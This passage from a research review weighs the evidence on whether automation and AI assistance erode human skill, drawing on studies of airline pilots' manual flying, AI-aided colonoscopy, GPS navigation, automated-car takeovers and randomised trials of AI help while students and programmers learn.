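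All 30 pilots agreed that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, and 53 percent agreed strongly. Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence. That is probably right if they had the licence standard in mind, but the questionnaire did not mention a standard, and a pilot who earned a 3 had still flown the manoeuvre. Most of the pilots were also aware of the problem, since 79 percent agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time.

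Similarly, 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots said that flying highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. Yet the examiner judged that most of them flew to a desirable standard, while the average grade in Gillen's group was below the licence standard on every manoeuvre. The tasks and scales differed, but the comparison suggests that pilots can sense a decline without knowing whether they still meet a standard.

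Gillen found no significant difference in grades between 12 widebody pilots, who typically make few landings, and 18 narrowbody pilots, who make many. This seems to contradict the results from the European airline, but a five-point grade is a coarse measure, and groups this small would reliably reveal only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The widebody pilots also had more experience with older aircraft, which Gillen thinks may have offset their lack of recent landings.

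### "Mostly intact" and "eroded"

Casner and colleagues describe hand-flying skill as "largely intact", while Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that it can erode. The four research groups that reported error rates or grades used different tasks, pilots and standards.

| Study | Pilots | Raw-data task | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers | Arrival, approach and missed approach | Within 10 knots and 300 feet, course needle on the scale | Missed on 10% of assignments |
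| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57, nearly all randomly selected | Approach after losing automation | Within one dot of each beam | 16% of pilots failed |
| Ebbatson | 66 volunteers | Approach and missed approach on one engine | Examiner's rating of "desirable" | 22% of pilots fell short |
| Gillen | 30 | Five manoeuvres without a briefing | Grade 4 of 5 | Average below 4 on all five |

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions. During the raw-data approach, one of Casner's 16 pilots reached the end of the localiser scale and two reached the end of the glide slope scale (6 and 13 percent). Among the 57 European pilots, six strayed more than one dot from the localiser and eight from the glide slope (11 and 14 percent). The end of the scale is a looser limit than one dot, so these figures are not evidence that Casner's 747 pilots flew more accurately.

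The researchers judged the errors against different reference points. Casner and colleagues compared hand-flying with navigation and fault diagnosis, where pilots made more serious mistakes, and found that hand-flying had held up well by comparison. The European researchers compared long-haul pilots with pilots who landed more often, and found the long-haul pilots less accurate. Both conclusions can be true, since a pilot's average error can double and still stay within the limits, as it probably had for many of the 20 captains who passed. Casner and colleagues cite Ebbatson's work as evidence of mere "rustiness", although Ebbatson described the weaker pilots as close to the limits of acceptability.

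The margin a pilot has left matters for fallback capacity. A test that records only whether pilots pass misses a loss of margin until some of them start to fail, whereas a continuous measure of error can detect it earlier. But a larger average error does not show that a pilot would fail in an emergency. Of these four studies, only the one by Casner and colleagues tested how pilots handled hidden instrument faults and navigated without the computer, so the evidence that supervising automation weakens cognitive skills more than hand-flying skills comes largely from 16 volunteers.

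### What these tests cannot show

None of these researchers had an earlier score for the same pilots on the same task. A licence standard is a partial substitute, because every pilot must have met it at some point. But candidates prepare for a licence test, and Gillen's pilots flew without a briefing, so some of the shortfall may come from a lack of preparation.

The researchers also could not randomly assign pilots to years of using more or less automation. Casner's pilots flew with the flight director on and then off, which showed how much the aid helped them that day but not whether years of using it had weakened their skill. Testing for that long-term effect would require comparable groups that used different amounts of automation over a long period, or at least repeated tests of the same pilots as they moved from short-haul to long-haul work.

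Recent research has done little to fill these gaps. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) analyses existing data and proposes a training method, but does not test pilots again. Two other studies examined where pilots look. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior* (Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues) found that airline pilots flew better and had a lower workload with more automation, but spent less time looking at important flight instruments. *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance through Training* recorded the eye movements of 20 pilots during a manual approach and found that those who flew unstable approaches looked at various instruments too much or too little. Poor scanning could therefore be one reason pilots lose accuracy, but neither study followed pilots for years to see whether automation had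 changed their habits.

Surprise is also hard to reproduce. Ebbatson told his pilots beforehand that the automation would be unavailable and let them get used to flying on one engine before the exercise. Gillen's unbriefed manoeuvres and Casner's hidden faults were less predictable, but those pilots still knew they were being assessed in a simulator. An expert quoted in the trade publisher Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) calls simulator training "very forgiving" and points to the real weather, heavier traffic, fatigue and unexpected events that pilots face in flight. Ebbatson also expected pilots to perform better in a simulator than in the air, especially in abnormal situations, so his results may well overestimate how well they would cope with a real failure.

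## Field studies of colonoscopy and satellite navigation

The researchers who tested airline pilots had no earlier scores for comparison. Hospitals often have earlier data because they record the results of routine work. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main targets are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. When this rate is higher, fewer patients develop or die of bowel cancer in the years after the examination.

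Computer-aided detection, a form of AI, analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with computer-aided detection and 36.7 percent without it. Studies of everyday practice have often found no gain, and Zhou's unit at Stanford stopped using it after a three-month trial.

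### The Polish before-and-after study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how endoscopists performed without AI once they had started using it regularly. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

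| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*).

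How much we can learn about AI from the study by Budzyń and colleagues depends partly on how patients came to have a colonoscopy without it. The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a trial that randomly assigns patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. According to Clínic Barcelona's *accept trial* page, ACCEPT randomises by day, so everyone examined on the same day is in the same group. This allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI after the centres introduced it. But Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those done in the months before, and nobody randomised patients between those two periods.

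Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the later period were randomly assigned to that group. ACCEPT recruits from cancer screening programmes, whereas HMP Global's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills in Endoscopists* (2025) describes all 1,443 procedures as diagnostic.

ACCEPT's random allocation cannot reveal deskilling by itself either. If the same endoscopists work on days with and without AI, any loss of unaided skill will lower the comparison group's results and make the AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that it depends on whether the endoscopists in each comparison group had used AI, which would need to be checked for each trial.

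### Workload, patients, effort and chance

A heavier workload could explain the fall, because tired or hurried endoscopists may inspect the bowel less carefully. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI aid was introduced to 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it). These totals don't show whether individual endoscopists had busier days or the centres ran more sessions. Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the lining on the way out, which would be the obvious check. In the same reaction, Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted that the endoscopy department also went through major changes in the middle of the study.

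A change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop in Poland, because the detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas. If half of all patients have one and an endoscopist finds 57 percent of those, the detection rate is about 28 percent. If only 40 percent of the next group have one, the same endoscopist, still finding 57 percent, will have a detection rate of about 23 percent. That decrease is close to the one in Poland.

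The known differences between the two groups do not explain the decline, however. The later group had fewer women (55 percent compared with 62 percent), and men were more likely to have an adenoma found, so this change should have raised the detection rate. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73, meaning the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.73 times the earlier odds. Adjusting for differences between patients gave a ratio of 0.69, a slightly larger decline.

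An unmeasured difference in the patients would also have to be large to explain the drop in detection. Age had the strongest effect in the analysis, with patients aged 60 or over having 3.6 times the odds of a detection that younger patients had. If about half of the patients had a hidden trait with an equally strong effect, that share would have to fall by roughly 25 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points. Several smaller differences could add up to the same amount, but the patient mix seems to me a weaker explanation than the workload.

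Endoscopists may also have made less effort on days without the aid. They could see whether it was on, and someone used to a box appearing around each growth may search less actively without it. Zhou cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers of colonoscopy video moved their eyes less when the aid was running, but the experiment did not test whether this habit persists once the aid is off. Osmani doubts that clinicians with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, but thinks a change of habits is possible. Missing an adenoma is equally bad for the patient in either case, but the remedies differ, since a reminder or a checklist might correct a habit within a day.

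In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading. They argue that when an aid reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and move their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when the aid is missing or wrong. But endoscopists found fewer adenomas on days without AI, when better exposure should also have helped them.

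Chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.009). Still, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, which did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it seems, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, and missed significance only because the count varies more from patient to patient. The figure for advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, held steady, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include a rise or fall of nearly half.

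The detection rate is also limited as a measure of skill because it omits false alarms. An endoscopist who becomes choosier about what to remove will find fewer adenomas and remove less harmless tissue, without getting worse at telling them apart. To rule this out, researchers would need both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. From these they could calculate the sensitivity index (d′), which measures how well someone separates the two kinds of case. The rate in this study also excluded sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the loss might be larger for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They describe their whole study as hypothesis-generating.

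### Longer follow-up in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in adenoma detection over three years at a single Japanese centre. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each result falls above or below a target. A change in the slope of this total indicates a change in performance.

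Endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25 percent before AI was introduced improved, even in the rooms without AI. Those who started below 25 percent showed no significant change in the rooms without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomed this as robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also acknowledged that the study excluded beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

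The evidence is weaker than the editorial suggests. Endoscopists may improve over three years whether or not they use AI, and the study had no group that went without it. The better endoscopists might have improved even more without it. The final analysis included only a quarter of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy at the centre during the study.

A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter proposes that the aid distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That would impair their performance while using the aid, but it would not be a loss of unaided skill. The difference in cancer could also mean that higher-risk patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite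 the matching, which would make the unaided detection rate look better than it was.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen endoscopists in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp and estimated its size at 5 millimetres or more. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, this measure needs no laboratory result, and it includes serrated lesions.

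| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced group appears to have kept some of its gain only because the mix of endoscopists changed. Three of its members, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so members with higher rates counted for more in the group's average. Even if every endoscopist had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would have risen to about 36 percent. A department that tracks only its average could mistake a change of staff or rota for a change in skill.

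The trial provides evidence against a large loss but does not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced group, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning during the average of 17 months between those phases, so ordinary progress could have concealed some loss.

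Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, noting that the Polish endoscopists were using AI on other days throughout the later period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This could explain the Norwegian result, especially since the average for the last phase covers about 170 colonoscopies per experienced endoscopist. If these endoscopists missed more polyps in the first week and then recovered, as the Delft participants did within minutes in the simulator, the average would barely change. But this does not explain the Japanese result, because that centre used AI in half of its rooms for the full three years. Perhaps unaided detection dips when the aid is new and then recovers, but nobody has followed the same endoscopists closely enough to find out.

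Following individuals this way is difficult because the detection rate is noisy. In Norway, one experienced endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 percent between the first and last phases, and another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent. With so few patients, differences this large can easily arise by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in one endoscopist, a hospital would need roughly 820 colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it.

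Comparable evidence from other specialties is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty. Of the nine studies the review appraises in detail, only the Polish one measured how clinicians performed without AI after a period of using it. Sánchez chose the nine by judgement, and they do not include the Norwegian trial, so there may be other such studies. The review's strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The trial did not test whether radiologists who had used AI became worse at reading scans without it.

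### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Satellite navigation has been in everyday use much longer than AI in colonoscopy, so researchers can compare people with very different amounts of exposure. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed each driver to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use, then gave the drivers two navigation tasks in virtual mazes.

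In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. The researchers showed the paths in pairs, and drivers learned which path in each pair led to a hidden object. Drivers could use a spatial strategy, remembering where the object lay in relation to the landmarks, or memorise a response such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then paired the paths differently without moving the objects. Drivers who had learned the layout could still find the objects, while those who had memorised a turn often chose the wrong path. The other maze tested similar abilities, and afterwards the drivers drew a map of it and described how they had found their way.

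Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on the first attempt with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). They did not learn either maze more slowly. These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for about 7 percent of the variation between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS use with 11 measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

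About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back for an unplanned follow-up. Many had moved away or could not be reached, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more on the second attempt with the new pairs (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). They concluded that extensive GPS use had led to a decline in spatial memory.

The two rounds of testing do not agree well enough to support that. In the first round, lifetime GPS use was related to the first attempt with the new pairs but not significantly to the second (−0.08). In the follow-up, GPS use was related to the change on the second attempt but not on the first (0.05). Thirteen people are also too few for precise estimates. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling their data. A conventional two-sided interval for the map-drawing result, adjusted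 for the same two variables, would run from about −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero.

### Reverse causation

GPS use could correlate with poor navigation because GPS weakens the skill, or because people who navigate badly use GPS more (reverse causation). Topete, He and colleagues (2024) add in *How is GPS used?* that both could happen together, as poor navigators rely on GPS, practise less and get worse.

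Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that a poor sense of direction led people to use GPS more, by asking the drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with hours of GPS use (0.07). Drivers who felt more dependent on GPS did rate themselves lower (−0.58), so the researchers adjusted for the rating when they analysed dependence. In the follow-up, they also adjusted for each driver's earlier score and checked whether heavier users had come to rate their sense of direction lower.

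This approach works only if people's ratings reflect how well they navigate, and in this study they mostly did not. The ratings were unrelated to every measure in one maze, and in the other, drivers with higher ratings learned faster but did worse with the new pairs. A driver could therefore have a weak spatial memory, use GPS because of it and still report a good sense of direction. The follow-up check is even less informative, because the confidence interval for that correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.98, nearly the full possible range.

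Hours of GPS use are also a crude measure of how much navigating a person has handed over. Across two studies with 249 participants, Topete and colleagues found that people used GPS most often to estimate travel time and traffic, and used it less in places they knew. A commuter who leaves the map on to watch for traffic jams may log many hours while still choosing every turn. People who reported more dependence on GPS performed worse on an objective navigation test, but Topete and colleagues say that dependence could be either a cause or a result of poor navigation.

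Reverse causation can also make a technology look better than it is. Margondai and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology might protect against impairment, but people whose memory is failing may also stop using their devices.

### What the pooled GPS studies found

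Laura Miola and colleagues pooled 23 studies of GPS and navigation in a 2024 meta-analysis. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* that people who used GPS more had slightly poorer knowledge of their surroundings and a slightly poorer sense of direction. GPS use had no significant link with wayfinding, the ability to get from one place to another. Each result came from 11 studies, and most of the 23 studies tested people only once.

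Wayfinding is the most relevant of the three to fallback capacity, because a driver whose GPS fails still has to reach the destination. Sense of direction was measured by questionnaire, so it reflects confidence as well as ability. Poorer knowledge of the surroundings may only mean that people learned less about an area because GPS was guiding them through it, and they might learn the next area perfectly well without GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* similarly reports that healthy older drivers who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests.

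This is evidence against a general decline, but it does not rule one out. A result can be non-significant even when there is a small effect, and some of the pooled studies compared people navigating with GPS to people navigating without it on the same day, which does not test how years of use affect unaided skill. Like the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described, the older drivers had probably learned their skills before the technology arrived. A single test of young drivers cannot show whether they lost their skills (deskilling) or never developed them (never-skilling).

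### Comparing people with themselves and with each other

The Polish study compared largely the same endoscopists in two periods, so lasting differences between them, such as talent or training, cannot easily explain the fall. But other changes between the periods could, including changes in the workload, the patients or the way the department ran. The 50 drivers in the Montreal study all lived in the same city in the same years, so a change that affected everyone equally could not have produced the correlations, but lasting differences between drivers could have. The study's first round also cannot show that anyone's score declined, because there were no earlier scores to compare.

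Researchers can reduce both problems by measuring change in people who use different amounts of automation. Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up did this, but with only 13 people. Randomising which centres receive the AI first would also prevent the centres or their staff from choosing their own exposure. With enough data, Budzyń and colleagues could still have checked without randomisation whether the endoscopists who used AI most had declined most. But their 19 endoscopists averaged only 42 colonoscopies each before AI arrived and 34 without it afterwards, too few to score any one of them reliably.

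## Experiments in which the automation is taken away

In an experiment, researchers decide who works with automation and when it stops, unlike in the studies of Polish endoscopists and Montreal drivers. Some experiments test how well people take over a task they already know. Others give people AI help while they learn something new, then test them without it.

### Taking over within a session

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people choose routes in a simulated car-navigation task with different degrees of support from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. At one extreme people decided alone, and at the other the program decided while they watched. Then the program failed and they had to choose unaided. Decisions took longer after full automation than after manual work. People under full automation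 could report the basic facts of the situation as well as anyone, but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working through it. Intermediate levels of control reduced the problem.

A single session leaves almost no time for skill to decay. In the studies that Arthur and colleagues pooled, the few retests within a day showed almost no loss on average.

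*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine did. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened people's performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. An AI that proposes finished code or a diagnosis is therefore the riskier kind. The analysis summarised results by statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

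Researchers have studied the same problem in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is the interval between that request and the driver's response. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, gave drivers busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but handled the takeover less well. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers who could take over at their own pace, with no emergency, took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers can take the wheel before they are able to steer steadily again, which took roughly 35 to 40 seconds in *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014).

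In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a pooled analysis of 129 studies, drivers took longer to resume control if they had been holding a device and less time if they had already practised one takeover in the same experiment. These drivers still knew how to drive, but their readiness to take over varied. Withdrawal tests therefore need to specify when scoring starts. A score from the first minute without the aid reflects both skill and readiness. A score taken after a warm-up is a better measure of skill, but it overstates how well people would handle a sudden failure.

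### AI help while people are learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students could ask GPT-4 anything, some used a tutor version of it, and a control group had no AI. The tutor version gave hints designed by teachers and withheld direct solutions, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). After the practice, all the students took an exam without AI.

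Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than the control group in practice and 17 percent lower in the unaided exam. Those with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The trial cannot show how much of the tutor's benefit came from giving hints instead of answers, because the researchers had also supplied it with the correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes.

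*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar test with programmers. The AI company Anthropic, which presents the trial as its own research, reports that 52 mostly junior software engineers took part. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mainly on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

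The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent (a chart in Anthropic's account shows about 65). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic calls it "17% lower". The 17 percent in the Turkish trial was a share of the control group's score, so that drop was proportionally smaller. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Anthropic suggests that this taught them to debug.

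The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
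| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The other twelve averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. But the engineers chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or keener to learn. Each row's average also comes from only two to seven people.

### Losing the assistant without warning

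*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised trials with adults recruited online. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions. Participants with the assistant could type "answer?" and receive the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems. The second trial repeated this with a test beforehand, and the third used reading questions.

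| Trial | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. As a result, they excluded 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group. If 26 percent of the AI group would have failed without help, about 44 of the 185 AI users in the analysis should have been excluded. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest solved about 75 percent, as many as the control group.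 The second trial based its exclusions on the test taken beforehand, so its gap of 6 points is a better estimate for fractions than the first trial's 17.

Some of the shortfall came from participants' unwillingness to try. Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in each trial if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Someone whose assistant fails during real work usually has more reason to persist, but a reviewer with a long queue of routine cases might behave much like these participants.

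The second trial also shows why comparisons between ways of using AI can mislead. On the final problems, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, and those who had not used the AI solved 89 percent. The control group had not used AI either and solved 77 percent, so AI use cannot explain the 12-point difference. The people who chose not to use the AI were probably more capable or more motivated, although the groups had scored about the same on three easy problems beforehand. Such differences could also explain some of the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers, and some of the gaps among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

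Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the result could reflect a brief difficulty in restarting, like a driver's in the first seconds back at the wheel, as well as weaker learning. They say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Trials that found no loss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, study several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. AI improved the replies by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. The AI users did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

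The follow-up covered the root cause of the problem and details of the material from the case participants had just worked on, so people who had found a good answer with AI could remember it. They might still have struggled with a new case. Cruces and colleagues conclude only that the gains with AI did not come purely from handing over the work.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this task scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, when the control group averaged 50 percent. They also wrote better unaided essays a week later, by 0.24 standard deviations. The later test result is less secure than the immediate one, because the difference is 0.21 standard deviations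 and a simple comparison of 211 people has a standard error of about 0.14, but nothing in these results suggests harm.

Law students may benefit too. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota discusses a randomised trial in which students who used AI early in a legal task did better when they later worked without it.

Differences in how people used the AI could explain why some of these findings conflict. In the second fraction trial, 61 percent of the people with an assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 percent of the undergraduates who used AI as working with it, mostly to have concepts explained, and only 9 percent as having it do the work. The undergraduates knew they had to learn the topic, and their pay depended on how well they did. That cannot be the whole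 explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's programmers also knew a quiz was coming, although the researchers had encouraged them to work fast. The tests also differed. Reading a good explanation can teach someone facts about gene editing, but learning to find errors in code probably takes practice.

### Learning less is different from losing a skill

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites the Turkish students, the programmers and the Polish endoscopists as evidence that sustained reliance on AI can weaken a worker's skill. Only the endoscopists had the skill before they used AI. The programmers had never used Trio, and the students were still learning the mathematics they were tested on. The low scores in these two groups show that they learned less than they would have without AI, which is closer to never-skilling than to skill loss.

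In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested people before, during and after AI help. They randomly assigned 124 adults to solve logic puzzles with no AI, with cheap AI hints or with expensive ones. Each hint revealed the position of one of six objects. Between the first and last unaided phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, and people with cheap hints improved by 1.32. A before-and-after comparison of the cheap-hint group alone would have shown a gain but missed the slower learning.

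The evidence for slower learning is weak because the difference reached only the 10 percent significance level in a one-sided test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had received cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, and those without AI took about 92. Wu and colleagues also used each person's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict their final unaided performance. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for hints and too low for those who had not.

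Novices are more practical to study because they can gain a measurable amount of skill in half an hour. An expert has little left to learn about the task and would need months of reduced practice to lose much skill. Random assignment is also easier in a classroom or an online panel than in a hospital.

Evidence from experienced workers is scarce, and one result goes against the expected loss. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not improve. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration of the same trial, describes AI access together with training in using it for patent drafting. The senior lawyers may therefore have gained from the training, from the AI's suggestions or from both. Either way, AI can add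 to an expert's knowledge as well as reduce practice, and the two effects may take different amounts of time to appear.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers, and some people left while others joined. By the last wave, nearly 96 percent used AI every day. Accuracy fell from 95 to 48 percent across the four test problems, but the problems became harder, so the drop does not show a decline over time. Participants could also use ChatGPT to solve them, so the study did not measure unaided skill. It had no control group either, so it could not have shown that AI had changed that skill.

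### What a trial of lost expertise would need

To find out whether using AI reduces expertise, researchers would have to recruit people who can already do a task to a known standard, test them without AI, and randomly assign some of them to use it. After months of ordinary work, the researchers would test everyone again without AI, on new cases. The comparison group would keep working by hand and take the same tests, so that the researchers could separate the effect of AI from practice gained on the tests and from any changes in caseloads or working conditions that affected everyone.

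Gan and Gan propose a version for organisations that want everyone to have the tool eventually. Teams adopt it in a random order (a stepped-wedge design), and the researchers compare teams that have used it for different lengths of time, adjusting for changes that affect all teams. They also record how much unaided work and training people do. A separately randomised training programme could then show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline in skill. If skill does not decline even though practice has fallen, Gan and Gan would conclude that the skill loss they assume may be weak for that task.

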